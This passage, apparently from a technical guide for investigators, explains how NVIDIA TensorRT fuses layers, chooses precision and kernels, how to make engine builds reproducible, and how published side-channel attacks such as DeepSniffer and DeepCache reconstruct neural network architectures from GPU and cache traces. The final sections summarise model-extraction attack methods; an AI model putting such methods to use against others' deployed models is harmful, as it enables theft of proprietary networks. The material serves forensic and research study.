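Even in version 11, the types in the file do not fully describe the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* notes that the TF32 flag remains. In TF32 mode, the GPU's matrix multiplication units, called Tensor Cores, round FP32 inputs to about FP16 precision but keep the range of FP32, then add the products in FP32. TensorRT allows TF32 by default but does not guarantee it, so a layer with FP32 tensors may use either TF32 or ordinary FP32 arithmetic.

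A cast can also be misleading. If a developer casts the FP16 inputs of a matrix multiplication to FP32, TensorRT merges the casts into the multiplication. The resulting kernel still reads FP16 but adds up the products in FP32. Release 11.3 added a similar option for fused attention.

The engine stores INT4 weights in 4 bits, but the kernel converts them back to a floating-point format before multiplying. This shrinks the engine file and reduces the memory traffic from reading weights. The multiplications still run in FP16, BF16 or FP32.

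Some hardware also lacks a kernel for the requested format. According to NVIDIA, FP8 convolutions with large filters, such as 7 × 7, fall back to FP16 or FP32 on several GPU generations, including the H100's. ResNets start with a 7 × 7 convolution, so the first layer of an FP8 ResNet could run in FP16 on an H100.

### How Q/DQ nodes change the fusions

When the builder compiles a quantised ONNX file, it merges the DQ nodes before a convolution, the convolution and the Q node after it into one layer that works on INT8 data. A device that followed the file literally would instead round each tensor to INT8, convert it straight back to floating point and run the convolution in floating point. Four of the seven ONNX nodes in the layer `__mye15868_conv_act_pool_myl0_2` are format conversions, two DQ and two Q.

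The builder also moves Q nodes earlier and DQ nodes later, so that more of the network runs in low precision. NVIDIA's *Explicit Quantization* explains that a node can swap places with an operation only if the order doesn't affect the result. Max pooling meets this condition, because rounding never turns the larger of two values into the smaller, but average pooling does not. With a scale of 1, averaging 0.4 and 1.4 gives 0.9, which rounds to 1, whereas rounding first gives 0 and 1, whose average of 0.5 rounds to 0. The builder can still run average pooling in INT8 by fusing it with its neighbouring Q and DQ nodes. The positions of the nodes in the file therefore do not reliably show where the device converts data.

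Poor placement of Q/DQ nodes can prevent a fusion. In the three-kernel version of the ResNet-18 block, the shortcut convolution C₃ absorbs the addition, whose other input comes from C₂. The fused kernel can write INT8 if C₂'s result is in INT8, but if that result stays in FP16, the kernel has to write FP16 and the next Q node needs a separate step. A Q/DQ pair between C₃ and the addition stops C₃ from absorbing the addition. In either case, the block would probably need four kernels instead of three.

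The sample data used for calibration can also affect fusion. Suppose two quantised branches feed an operation that takes the larger of each pair of values. TensorRT can compare the INT8 values directly and convert the result back once, but only if both branches have the same scale. Calibrating on different samples could make the scales unequal and leave extra conversions in the engine. TensorRT 11 also avoids this shortcut when an engine's weights can be replaced later and the replacement could make equal scales unequal.

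An investigator should therefore predict the fused layers from the quantised ONNX file, not from the FP32 model it came from.

### What precision looks like from outside

**Kernel names** often contain the format. Shafi and colleagues recorded kernels on a Jetson board whose names begin with `trt_volta_h884cudnn`, where `h884` refers to FP16 Tensor Core instructions. A missing format code is weak evidence about precision, because some names omit it. For example, NVIDIA gives the tactic of the INT8 layer discussed above as `sm80_trt_conv_act_pool_v3_tile_rows_8_tile_cols_120`, which doesn't indicate INT8.

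**Conversion kernels** can appear where neighbouring layers use different formats, so a partly quantised network may have many of them. According to a reply in the forum thread *Post-Training Quantization (PTQ) for semantic segmentation model running on Jetson Orin NX*, unquantised layers in the middle of a network force TensorRT to add these conversions, which can slow the network down.

**Tensor sizes** can depend on precision through padding as well as through the number of bytes per value. NVIDIA recommends that channel counts be multiples of 4 for TF32, 8 for FP16 and 32 for INT8, and TensorRT can pad a tensor when a Tensor Core kernel needs it. In a convolution with 100 input and 100 output channels, padding could raise both numbers to 104 in FP16, which adds 8% to the multiplications, or to 128 in INT8, which adds 64%. Someone who estimates the number of channels from an INT8 trace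 could then get 128 for any layer with 97 to 128 channels.

**Memory traffic** falls at lower precision because each value takes fewer bytes. A tensor in the first stage of ResNet-18 takes up 0.8 megabytes in FP32, 0.4 in FP16 and 0.2 in INT8. Main-memory traffic can fall even more, because the INT8 tensor fits in the Jetson AGX's cache and the FP32 tensor does not.

**Engine size and run time** usually fall as well. Shafi and colleagues measured three image classifiers on Jetson hardware. Their software included CUDA 10.1, from 2019, so these are older figures:

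| Network | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.0 MB, 3.90 ms | 24.3 MB, 1.7 ms | 12.1 MB, 1.34 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 113.4 MB, 8.82 ms | 52.1 MB, 3.47 ms | 26.5 MB, 2.32 ms |
| Inception-v3 | 108.1 MB, 13.8 ms | 49.1 MB, 5.16 ms | 25.3 MB, 3.42 ms |

The largest loss of accuracy was about 2%. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, which would take about 44 megabytes in FP32, 22 in FP16 and 11 in INT8. The FP16 and INT8 engines are close to these sizes, but the FP32 engine is much larger, so dividing an engine's size by the number of weights only roughly indicates its precision.

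The times need more caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Shafi and colleagues give 3.93 milliseconds for a ResNet-18 engine that they describe as FP16, which is almost exactly the FP32 time in the table. One of the two labels may be wrong. Two further builds of that engine ran in 5.34 and 6.21 milliseconds, so rebuilding at the same precision changed the time by more than the difference between the FP16 and INT8 times in the table.

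NVIDIA compared FP8 with FP16 on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU. The FP8 engine was 48% smaller and 1.39 times as fast for an image encoder, and 34% smaller and 1.45 times as fast for a text encoder. Finding FP4 narrows down the possible hardware, since PyTorch's *Quantization (INT8 / FP8 / FP4)* lists a Blackwell or newer GPU as a requirement for NVFP4.

Lower precision can even make a network slower, so a slow engine could still be running in INT8. In the forum post *Worse performance after quantization on TensorRT*, a developer reports that an object detector on a Jetson Orin NX handled 580 queries a second in FP16/BF16 but only 380 after quantisation to INT8. This is one user's unexplained result, but it is consistent with the extra conversions and blocked fusions described above.

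### Checking the precision of an engine

The first step is to find out which TensorRT version built the engine and to read the ONNX file. For a version 11 engine, the file's tensor types, casts and Q/DQ nodes give the expected precision of each layer. For an older engine, the file is reliable only if the developer used strong typing. Without it, Q/DQ nodes still determine where INT8 applies, but the builder could choose between the floating-point formats.

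The types of a network's inputs and outputs are weak evidence of the precision its layers run in. The example FP16 conversion in NVIDIA's *Migrating from Weak Typing to Strong Typing* keeps the inputs and outputs in their original types, so an engine that accepts and returns FP32 may use FP16 everywhere else.

**2. List the types in the engine.** The detailed layer list gives a data type for each layer's inputs, constants and outputs. Constants include the weights. This script prints the types from the `layers.json` file exported by `trtexec`:

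```
import json

for layer in json.load(open("layers.json"))["Layers"]:
    types = {part: [t["Datatype"] for t in layer.get(part, [])]
             for part in ("Inputs", "Constants", "Outputs")}
    print(layer["Name"], types, layer.get("TacticName"))
```

It works with the version 11 layout. For many version 10 engines, the script would need to read the combined `Format/DataType` field instead.

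For convolutions and matrix multiplications, the types have the following likely meanings:

| Inputs | Weights | Output | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | INT8 | INT8 | INT8 arithmetic, with the next Q node fused in |
| INT8 | INT8 | FP16 or FP32 | INT8 arithmetic, with the result left in higher precision |
| FP16 | INT4 | FP16 | Weights stored in 4 bits, FP16 arithmetic |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | FP16 products, added up in FP16 or FP32 |
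| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | FP32 or TF32 arithmetic |

A few FP32 constants in an INT8 layer are normal. NVIDIA's example layer has INT8 inputs, weights and outputs, plus two FP32 constants with 64 values each. The layer has 64 output channels, so the constants are probably scales and biases.

**3. A profiler can confirm the types.** The kernel names and conversion kernels in an Nsight Systems trace should agree with the listed types. Adding `--gpu-metrics-device all` to the profiling command also records how busy the Tensor Cores are. Activity during an FP32 convolution suggests TF32, which the investigator can test by building a reference engine with the TF32 flag disabled. No activity does not rule out FP16 or INT8, because the builder sometimes picks a kernel that doesn't use Tensor Cores.

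If the developer stored only layer names in the engine, the second step yields no data types. The investigator then has to rely on reference engines, building several in each plausible format.

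## Finding out which kernels were chosen, and making the choice repeatable

Even after fusion and precision are settled, TensorRT often has several kernels that could run the same layer. It times them and picks the fastest, which can change from one build to the next. If a deployed engine and a reference engine use different kernels, an investigator has to work out whether the models differ or only TensorRT's timings did.

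### How the builder chooses a kernel

For each layer of the fused network, the builder goes through four steps:

1. It lists the tactics that can handle the layer's shape and number format, leaving out any that need more scratch memory than the developer allows.
2. It looks for earlier measurements in the timing cache and reuses any that match.
3. It runs each remaining tactic on the target GPU and averages the times. NVIDIA gives the default as at least four runs.
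4. It keeps the fastest, after allowing for the cost of converting data between layouts.

The cache also works within a single build. If two layers have the same parameters and the same input and output tensors, the builder times the tactics once and applies the result to both. ResNets and transformers repeat the same block many times, so one unlucky measurement can change the kernel in several layers.

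An idle GPU runs at a low clock speed and takes a moment to speed up when work arrives, so a tactic timed during that moment seems slower than it is. Two builds running on one GPU at the same time also distort each other's timings.

Some of the variation comes from settings that developers choose deliberately. A developer can lower the builder's optimisation level from its default of 3, which shortens the search but may cause the builder to miss the fastest kernel. If the device shares its GPU with other programs, the developer can limit the build to, for example, half of the GPU's computing resources, so that the builder picks kernels that suit those conditions. A reference engine built on a whole, idle GPU may then contain different kernels.

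In release 11.1, NVIDIA added a Global Performance Tuner, which builds complete engines with different internal settings, times them and keeps the fastest valid one. Noise can affect these timings too, and because the tuner chooses between complete engines, a small difference in time could change many kernels at once.

### Reading a kernel name

A profiler identifies each kernel by name. Shafi and colleagues recorded this one on a Jetson board:

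```
trt_volta_h884cudnn_256x64_ldg8_relu_exp_interior_nhwc_tn_v1
```

These names are internal labels with no documented format. The table gives the likely meaning of each part, based on how Nvidia's libraries usually name kernels.

| Part | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| `trt` | The kernel comes with TensorRT |
| `volta` | Nvidia wrote it for the Volta generation of GPUs |
| `h884` | It uses FP16 Tensor Core instructions that work on 8 × 8 × 4 pieces of a matrix product |
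| `cudnn` | It belongs to the same family as the convolution kernels in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network routines |
| `256x64` | Each group of threads computes a tile of 256 × 64 output values |
| `ldg8` | Each thread reads eight values from memory at a time |
| `relu` | It can apply a ReLU to the result |
| `nhwc` | The channels of each pixel are next to each other in memory |
| `tn` | It treats one of the two input matrices as transposed |

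The meanings of `exp` and `interior` are less clear, and `v1` is probably a version number.

The hardware part only sets a lower limit on the GPU's generation, because newer GPUs can often run kernels written for older ones. Any TensorRT kernel on a V100, a Volta GPU, also helps to date the software, because TensorRT 10.4 was the last release to support that GPU's compute capability, 7.0, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*.

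The tile size can reveal the size of a layer if the profiler also reports how many groups of threads the kernel launched. A convolution's output can be treated as a matrix with one row for each position in the image and one column for each channel. A ResNet-18 layer with 56 × 56 positions and 64 channels has 3,136 rows and 64 columns. Dividing 3,136 rows by 256 gives 12.25, so a kernel with 256 × 64 tiles needs 13 groups, one per tile. Someone who sees 13 groups and assumes a single column of tiles would infer between 3,073 and 3,328 positions, which for one square image means 56 × 56 or 57 × 57.

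A kernel's name does not include the filter size, the exact number of channels or the layer's place in the network. Several layers can use the same kernel, so the names alone do not identify the layers.

A kernel's name also doesn't determine how long it takes to run. In *Demystifying TensorRT*, Shafi and colleagues ran the same pedestrian detector engine on both of their Jetson boards. A kernel with 256 × 64 tiles took 8.96 milliseconds on the Xavier NX and 11.76 on the Xavier AGX, although the AGX had more cores and a slightly higher clock speed. Times from one board are therefore poor reference values for another, even when the kernels match.

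Newer kernel names follow other patterns. NVIDIA's example `sm80_trt_conv_act_pool_v3_tile_rows_8_tile_cols_120` starts with the compute capability (`sm80` means 8.0, as on the A100) and ends with the tile dimensions.

### One layer, two builds

Shafi and colleagues also published the times the builder measured in two builds for seven candidate kernels for the fused layer `res2a_branch1 + res2a + res2a_relu`, apparently from ResNet-18. All seven kernel names begin with `trt_volta_h884cudnn`, so the table lists only the parts that differ.

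| Kernel | Build 1 (ms) | Build 2 (ms) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `256x64`, `interior` | **0.0432** | 0.0427 | −1% |
| `256x64`, `medium` | 0.0480 | **0.0426** | −11% |
| `128x128`, `small` | 0.0468 | 0.0481 | +3% |
| `256x64_sliced1x2`, `small` | 0.0479 | 0.0514 | +7% |
| `128x128`, `interior` | 0.0482 | 0.0473 | −2% |
| `256x64_sliced1x2`, `medium` | 0.0498 | 0.0498 | 0% |
| `256x128`, `medium` | 0.0521 | 0.0529 | +2% |

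In build 1, the `interior` kernel was fastest and the `medium` kernel was 11% slower. In build 2, the time for `interior` hardly changed, but the time for `medium` dropped by 11%. This made `medium` faster by 0.0001 milliseconds, or about 0.2%, so the builder chose it instead.

The unit in the original caption is garbled. Milliseconds fit much better than microseconds, although the unit looks like a damaged "µs". A time of 0.0432 milliseconds is about one fortieth of the 1.7 milliseconds that Shafi and colleagues give for a whole FP16 ResNet-18. Microseconds cannot be right, because the GPU on the larger board completes only about 49 clock cycles in 0.0432 microseconds. Its 64 Tensor Cores can each do 64 multiplications per cycle, so together they could do about 200,000 in that time, while this layer in ResNet-18 needs nearly 13 million.

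Both winning kernels use the same instructions and the same tile size. A power trace or a coarse timing trace would probably look the same for either. They may even add numbers in the same order, in which case this change would not affect the network's output.

### Why a different kernel can give different numbers

FP16 stores 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. This makes it easy to see how the order of addition changes a result:

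```
import numpy as np

big, one = np.float16(2048), np.float16(1)
print((big + one) + one)   # 2048.0
print(big + (one + one))   # 2050.0
```

In the first calculation, 2,048 + 1 should be 2,049, which is halfway between the two nearest representable numbers, 2,048 and 2,050. The computer rounds to the one whose last stored binary digit is zero, which is 2,048. The same thing happens when it adds the second 1. In the other calculation, the computer adds the two ones first to get 2, and 2,048 + 2 is 2,050, which needs no rounding.

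A convolution kernel adds up hundreds or thousands of products for each output value, and its design determines which ones it adds together first. In the table of candidates, `sliced1x2` probably means that two groups of threads each add half of the products and then combine their totals. Suppose the products are 2,048, 1, 1 and 1. A single running total in FP16 stays at 2,048, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding in two halves, (2,048 + 1) + (1 + 1), gives 2,048 + 2 = 2,050. Neither result matches the exact sum of 2,051 rounded to FP16, which is 2,052.

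The `h` in `h884` probably means that these kernels keep their running totals in FP16. Nvidia generally uses `s884` for kernels that multiply FP16 numbers but add them in FP32. FP32 makes the rounding errors much smaller but does not remove them. For example, adding 1 twice to 16,777,216 in FP32 still gives 16,777,216.

Some kernels also use a different algorithm. Winograd convolution, for example, replaces many multiplications with additions, so its intermediate values differ from those of an ordinary convolution.

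Such differences usually change the predicted label only when two classes are almost tied. In *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, when two engines disagreed on an image, one engine's label was always among the other's top five.

### How often a rebuild changed the label

The best evidence comes from the two studies by Shafi and colleagues, which now describe old software.

For *Demystifying TensorRT*, Shafi and colleagues built three engines of each model on each of two Jetson boards and compared the engines' labels on 60,000 predictions. The table shows how many predictions differed between pairs of engines for four image classifiers. The paper lists only the models whose engines disagreed on the same board, so groups shown as all zeros are inferred from their absence in the paper.

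| Model | Two engines on the NX | Two engines on the AGX | One engine on each board |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0 | 0 | 422 |
| ResNet-18 | 0 or 105 | 183 to 243 | 359 to 380 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 0 or 269 | 438 to 451 |
| Inception-v4 | 0 | 296 to 497 | 288 to 485 |

When engines built on the same board disagreed, they did so on roughly 0.1 to 0.8% of predictions. But in four of the eight combinations of model and board, all three builds gave the same labels. On the AGX, two of the three VGG-16 engines agreed on every image, and both differed from the third on 269 images. Rebuilding seems to produce one of a few possible sets of outputs rather than a new set every time. An investigator who builds only two reference engines could therefore find no differences and wrongly conclude that the build is stable.

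The number of mismatches does not show whether two engines came from the same board. Two Inception-v4 engines on the AGX differed on 497 predictions, while one of them differed from the NX engines on only 300.

These rates may be higher than a user would see with ordinary photographs. The paper describes a set of exactly 60,000 deliberately corrupted images, made up of 15 kinds of noise at two strengths, 100 classes and 20 images per class. If the comparison used these images, the noise probably left more of them close to a tie.

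The kernels also changed between builds. One kernel with 128 × 128 tiles ran nine times in the first Inception-v4 engine, eight times in the second and six times in the third. The network has 149 convolutions, so the changes involved only a small part of it, but a detector that required exactly nine calls would have rejected two genuine builds of the same model.

*Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs* repeats the earlier mismatch counts, with Inception-v4 relabelled as Inception-v3, so it should not count as a second confirmation of them. But Shafi and colleagues added two useful experiments. The first repeated the comparison with FP32 engines:

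| Model and board | FP32 mismatches | Mismatches after reusing the kernel choices |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, NX | 85 to 89 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, AGX | 95 to 151 | 0 |
| VGG-16, AGX | 0 or 223 | 0 |
| Inception-v3, AGX | 161 to 347 | 0 |

The FP32 mismatches were not limited to ResNet-18 on the AGX, so reduced precision cannot be the only cause. For the last column, Shafi and colleagues saved the kernel chosen for every layer in `AlgorithmCache.txt` and made later builds use the same choices, and all the mismatches disappeared. This is strong evidence that kernel selection caused them, although it rests on three engines per model.

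Reusing the saved choices also made the running times nearly match. Ordinary builds of ResNet-18 on the AGX had differed by more than 2 milliseconds, while three builds with the saved choices took 3.93, 3.93 and 3.94 milliseconds. This agreement is surprisingly close, because Shafi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.87 milliseconds for a single engine. It is plausible that reusing the choices makes running times more consistent, but an investigator should not expect them to agree to a hundredth of a millisecond.

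Shafi and colleagues also tested two open-source compilers, AutoTVM and AutoScheduler. Each build produced an engine with different kernels, but the engines always assigned the same labels. The researchers attribute this agreement to a check that compares each new kernel's output with a reference and rejects the kernel if the error is too large. That explanation seems incomplete, because the check allows a relative error of one part in a thousand and would therefore accept small rounding differences that can change the label when the top two scores are nearly tied.

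### What NVIDIA guarantees now

NVIDIA still warns that separate builds of the same network can differ in output and speed.

A finished engine should produce bit-identical outputs each time it runs on the same input, and NVIDIA asks users to report any undocumented exception as a bug. One documented exception is the scatter operation, which writes values to chosen positions in a tensor. If two values have the same destination, either one may end up there.

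NVIDIA's build flag `kDISTRIBUTIVE_INDEPENDENCE` reduces the effect of an input's position in the batch by making supported layers apply identical operations to every item. It may slow the engine down. An investigator who cannot rely on this flag should send test inputs in the same batch and order each time.

None of these guarantees extends to a different type of GPU. A reply to daniel.widmann in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?* says that even the same tactic can give slightly different outputs on GPUs with different architectures, and that a tactic that works on one GPU may not be valid on another. Developers can now build one engine for several generations of GPU, an option that release 11.5 extended to Linux servers with ARM processors, so identical engine files on two machines may not give identical outputs.

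According to PyTorch's *Engine Caching*, TensorRT-RTX, Nvidia's version for consumer GPUs, compiles code when the network runs instead of timing competing kernels. It stores the compiled code in a runtime cache, so an investigator should preserve that cache along with the engine file.

### Making a build repeatable

If all the devices have the same GPU and software, the simplest way to get the same kernels is to build one engine and copy it to each device. Shafi and colleagues recommend this as an alternative to saving the kernel choices. When a rebuild is necessary, for example to make a reference engine, the following procedure gives the best chance of a match.

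**1. Steady the GPU.** Stop other work on it, run one build at a time and lock its clock. On an A100, the first of these commands fixes the clock at 1,410 megahertz. On a Jetson board, the second sets the clocks to their maximum for the current power mode:

```
sudo nvidia-smi --lock-gpu-clocks=1410,1410
sudo jetson_clocks
```

**2. Timing each tactic more often** and averaging the results reduces random noise, but only slowly. If single runs vary by 5%, an average of four varies by about 2.5% and an average of 16 by 1.25%. Separating the two leading kernels in build 2 would require reducing the variation to 0.1%, which would take 2,500 runs. In the forum post *TensorRT engines are built so differently with the same IBuilderConfig*, a user of version 8.0.1 reports that the engines' speeds still varied after raising the number of runs.

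**3. Save and reuse the timing cache.** With the old measurements available, the builder has no need to repeat a close contest. This script creates a cache on its first run and reuses it afterwards:

```
import os
import tensorrt as trt

logger = trt.Logger(trt.Logger.VERBOSE)
builder = trt.Builder(logger)
network = builder.create_network()
parser = trt.OnnxParser(network, logger)
assert parser.parse_from_file("model.onnx")

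config = builder.create_builder_config()
config.avg_timing_iterations = 16
config.set_flag(trt.BuilderFlag.EDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE)

saved = b""
if os.path.exists("timing.cache"):
    saved = open("timing.cache", "rb").read()
cache = config.create_timing_cache(saved)
assert config.set_timing_cache(cache, ignore_mismatch=False)

plan = builder.build_serialized_network(network, config)
assert plan is not None
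open("model.plan", "wb").write(plan)
open("timing.cache", "wb").write(cache.serialize())
```

A cache is specific to the GPU, the CUDA and TensorRT versions, and any build settings that affect the kernels. Setting `ignore_mismatch` to true lets the builder use measurements from a different set-up, so it could choose unsuitable kernels.

The cache covers the most common layers, including convolutions, matrix multiplications, pooling and softmax, but not every type. NVIDIA says that reusing it with the same network and settings can make TensorRT select identical tactics. However, a known issue in NVIDIA's reference pages for version 10.14.1 is that the same cache may not guarantee a reproducible build in all cases. Reusing the cache is worthwhile, but the result still needs checking.

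**4. Editing the cache if a layer still varies.** With the editable option on, the build log records each layer's name, its cache key, the available tactics and the one selected. According to NVIDIA, the developer can then assign a tactic to a layer by calling `ITimingCache::update` before the next build. The call returns false if the key does not exist. NVIDIA says the next build will report an error if the layer cannot use the assigned tactic.

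If the deployed engine contains detailed layer information, an investigator without the developer's cache can read the engine's tactics and try to assign the same ones to a reference engine. Any remaining difference in output is then less likely to come from kernel selection.

A record of the set-up should include the GPU model, the operating system, the driver, CUDA and TensorRT versions, the build settings, and any limit on the share of the GPU available during the build. It should also include the build log, and cryptographic hashes of the ONNX file, timing cache and engine so that any change to those files can be detected.

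A timing cache can contain compiled code, so NVIDIA advises treating it as an executable and loading it only from a trusted source. A developer sharing a cache with an outside auditor can leave out the compiled code by setting `DISABLE_COMPILATION_CACHE` during the build.

The last step is to compare the kernels. Export a layer list from each build with `trtexec`, as for the fusion check, and run:

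```
import json

def tactics(path):
    layers = json.load(open(path))["Layers"]
    return {l["Name"]: l.get("TacticName") for l in layers}

a, b = tactics("build1.json"), tactics("build2.json")
for name in sorted(a.keys() | b.keys()):
    if a.get(name) != b.get(name):
        print(name, a.get(name), b.get(name))
```

No output means the listed tactics match. Automatically generated layer names, such as those beginning with `__mye`, might change between builds even if the kernels do not, so any differences are worth checking by hand. Both engines should then process the same test inputs, ideally including some for which two classes are nearly tied.

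### Kernel records from before TensorRT 11

Older guides describe another way to fix the choice of kernels, an interface called `IAlgorithmSelector`. NVIDIA introduced the editable timing cache as its successor during version 10, and its *Removed C++ APIs and Replacements* confirms that version 11 no longer includes the selector. Scripts that use the selector will not compile with version 11, so the records they produced cannot be replayed directly.

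The kernels available to TensorRT have also changed between versions. Version 8.6.1 enabled cuDNN tactics by default and could also use cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. According to NVIDIA, version 11 no longer uses either library for its core operations and has removed the settings that selected them. A model that ran a cuDNN kernel under version 8 must use a different kernel when rebuilt under version 11, even on the same GPU.

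The word `cudnn` in a kernel name is not enough to identify the TensorRT version that built an engine. The `trt_` prefix in `trt_volta_h884cudnn` suggests that the kernel came with TensorRT rather than from the separate cuDNN library, so removing that library would not necessarily remove every kernel with such a name. The TensorRT version installed on the device can also differ from the one that built the engine. Developers can build version-compatible engines, which let a version 11 runtime execute a plan from version 10 with the kernels that the older builder chose.

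An upgrade can also change the timing. NVIDIA reports in the release notes for TensorRT 11.0 that some FP16 networks ran up to about 45% slower than under version 10.16.1 on one workstation GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q. The slowdown was mainly in fused kernels, including convolutions with an added bias. Someone comparing new traces from that GPU with version 10 records could mistake the upgrade for a change of model, so reference traces need a separate entry for each TensorRT version.

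## Judging whether the architecture can still be recovered from the execution trace

Many published methods infer a network's architecture from timing, memory traffic, power or emissions. Some identify the network from a list of known ones, while others reconstruct an unknown network layer by layer. Papers often call both "architecture extraction", but compilation often leaves identification possible and makes reconstruction much harder.

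### Why fusion harms reconstruction more than naming

Picking one network from a list of 15 takes about 3.9 bits of information (log₂ 15). If each layer can be one of seven types, reconstructing a 20-layer network means picking one of 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, possible sequences, which takes up to 56 bits before counting the layers' sizes and connections. Many of these sequences would make no sense as networks, but reconstruction still takes far more information than picking from the list.

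An observer can identify a network from a set of known candidates as long as their compiled versions differ. For example, ResNet-18 has 20 convolutions and ResNet-34 has 36, and convolutions normally keep their own kernels after fusion, so someone with reference engines for both networks can tell them apart without knowing which layers the builder merged. Reconstructing a network is harder because the observer has to undo the merging, and different definitions can compile to the same layers.

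An observer cannot identify the exact architecture from the trace when the candidates differ only in layers that fusion removes. For example, the image classifier VGG-16 has a common variant with a batch normalisation layer after every convolution. TensorRT can fold these layers into the convolutions, which leaves both networks with the same layers in the same sizes. The observer could then tell that the device runs a VGG-16, but not which version.

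### Reading a trace as a sentence

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) treats a kernel trace like a recording of speech, in which a listener can often work out a misheard word from the rest of the sentence. A kernel's measurements may fit several types of layer, but the neighbouring kernels make some types more likely than others. For instance, a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution.

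The method has three steps:

1. **Layer sequence.** A recurrent network estimates the layer type behind each kernel from its duration, how much it reads and writes, and how far back in the sequence its inputs come from. A decoder borrowed from speech recognition then picks the most likely sequence of layers.
2. **Connections.** If a kernel reads memory addresses that an earlier kernel wrote, the method connects the two layers.
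3. **Sizes.** ReLU kernels read almost their whole input from main memory, so the amount they read gives the size of the tensor.

Hu and colleagues used 8,500 randomly generated networks to train and validate the sequence step, then tested it on well-known networks. They measured the error rate as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the number of real layers. If the method misses one layer out of four, the error rate is 0.25. The error rate was 0.017 for VGG-19, 0.040 for ResNet-34, 0.068 for ResNet-152 and 0.144 for the more complex NASNet-Large. Context made a large difference on complex random networks, where the full method had an error rate of 0.104, compared with about 0.5 for a version that treated each kernel separately.

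The size estimates were also close. The tensors in the first stage of ResNet-18 have 200,704 values, and the method estimated 200,968.

These results come from PyTorch on an Nvidia K40, an old data-centre GPU. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker with physical access who could monitor the memory bus and the link between CPU and GPU. Their experiments used the GPU's own performance counters in place of a physical probe, so the measurements may have been cleaner than a real attacker would get.

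### What fusion does to each step

The method was designed for layers that launch several kernels, so its decoder merges neighbouring kernels that belong to the same layer. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that a single convolution can launch more than ten kernels and that a typical network runs between 65 and 1,500.

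Fusion makes one kernel do the work of several layers, but the decoder, which uses connectionist temporal classification, can output at most one layer per kernel. The example block from ResNet-18 is expected to run as three kernels, so the decoder could identify at most three of its nine operations. Even with perfect measurements, the error rate for the block would be at least 6/9, or about 0.67.

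Retraining the decoder with labels such as "convolution with ReLU" would remove this limit. The decoder would then recover the executed structure, which may be what an investigator wants anyway. Recovering the nominal model would still require guessing which layers the builder had removed.

The size step loses its main source of information because the fused block has no separate ReLU kernels. An observer could instead use the amount of data each convolution writes, but would need to know the precision. In INT8, a first-stage tensor of ResNet-18 takes up 200,704 bytes. Someone who assumes FP32, with four bytes per value, would infer 50,176 values, the size of a third-stage tensor.

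The connections between layers are likely to survive optimization best. A convolution fused with an addition must still read the other branch's result, so the shortcut remains visible on the memory bus unless that result stays in the GPU's cache.

Hu and colleagues suggested that optimising a network with TVM, an open-source compiler, might make the attack harder, but they did not test this. They also expected their method to work at lower precision as long as the framework scheduled the layers in much the same way.

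### A change of framework is enough to cause errors

Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, in *Decepticon* (2023), gave the same method traces of convolutional networks from other developers, apparently without retraining it:

| Source of the model | Kernels in the trace | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSniffer results | 222 | 0.091 |
| PyTorch model from the DeepSniffer project | 256 | 0.567 |
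| NVIDIA, PyTorch | 1,235 | 2.628 |
| Google, TensorFlow | 3,399 | 6.274 |
| Amazon, MXNet | 2,652 | 6.768 |

An error rate above 1 means that correcting the prediction takes more edits than the network has layers. This can happen only if the method predicts many layers that do not exist. The long traces would explain those extra layers, because these networks launched more kernels than the decoder allowed for, whereas a fused network would launch fewer.

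The comparison shows that the decoder had learned patterns specific to one software set-up. Reconstruction may still be possible on the others, because a decoder trained on TensorFlow traces might have done much better on the Google model.

### Reconstructing compiled networks

*Layer sequence extraction of optimized DNNs using side-channel information leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that fused networks can still be reconstructed. It uses GPU traces of TVM-optimised networks and reports that fusion makes earlier attacks fail on these networks. Its method first learns the fusion patterns and predicts which operations the trace contains. A second model then uses the order of events to predict the sequence of layers. The paper reports that this method outperforms earlier ones and works on both recurrent and convolutional networks.

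A model of this kind can restore missing layers only by learning what usually accompanies a fused kernel. If batch normalisation followed nearly every convolution in its training data, it would tend to add one after every convolution. That would be wrong for the plain version of VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation, though right for ResNet-18. TensorRT also has its own fusion rules and kernels, so the method would need new training data to work on a TensorRT engine.

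*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed networks that the compilers TVM and Glow had turned into programs for an Intel processor. The spying program ran on the same processor as the victim program and measured which parts of the cache the victim used. Earlier cache attacks, which generally watched for calls to a shared mathematics library, do not work here because each compiled program contains its own code for the calculations.

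Compilation also created a new source of information. The compilers split each operator's calculation into blocks to use the cache well. The block sizes depend on the operator's dimensions, so each operator has a characteristic rhythm of memory accesses. Liu and colleagues compared these rhythms with a database of known operators and chose the closest match. They built the database from 30 image classifiers and kept the two test networks out of the training data.

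The table shows the percentage of operator types and settings, such as filter size and number of channels, identified correctly. Each processor core has its own level-one cache, while all cores share the last-level cache.

| Compiler and network | Types, level-one cache | Settings, level-one cache | Types, last-level cache | Settings, last-level cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.6 |
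| TVM, VGG-16 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 71.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, VGG-16 | 81.3 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |

Each network has only about 20 operators, so a single mistake lowers the score for types by about five points.

In the level-one cache, less efficient code was sometimes harder to identify, so a faster program is not necessarily more private. One of Glow's convolution loops reads 1,024 cache lines in a cache that holds 512, so it fills the cache twice and leaves no visible pattern. The same kind of code remained recognisable in the last-level cache, which is much larger.

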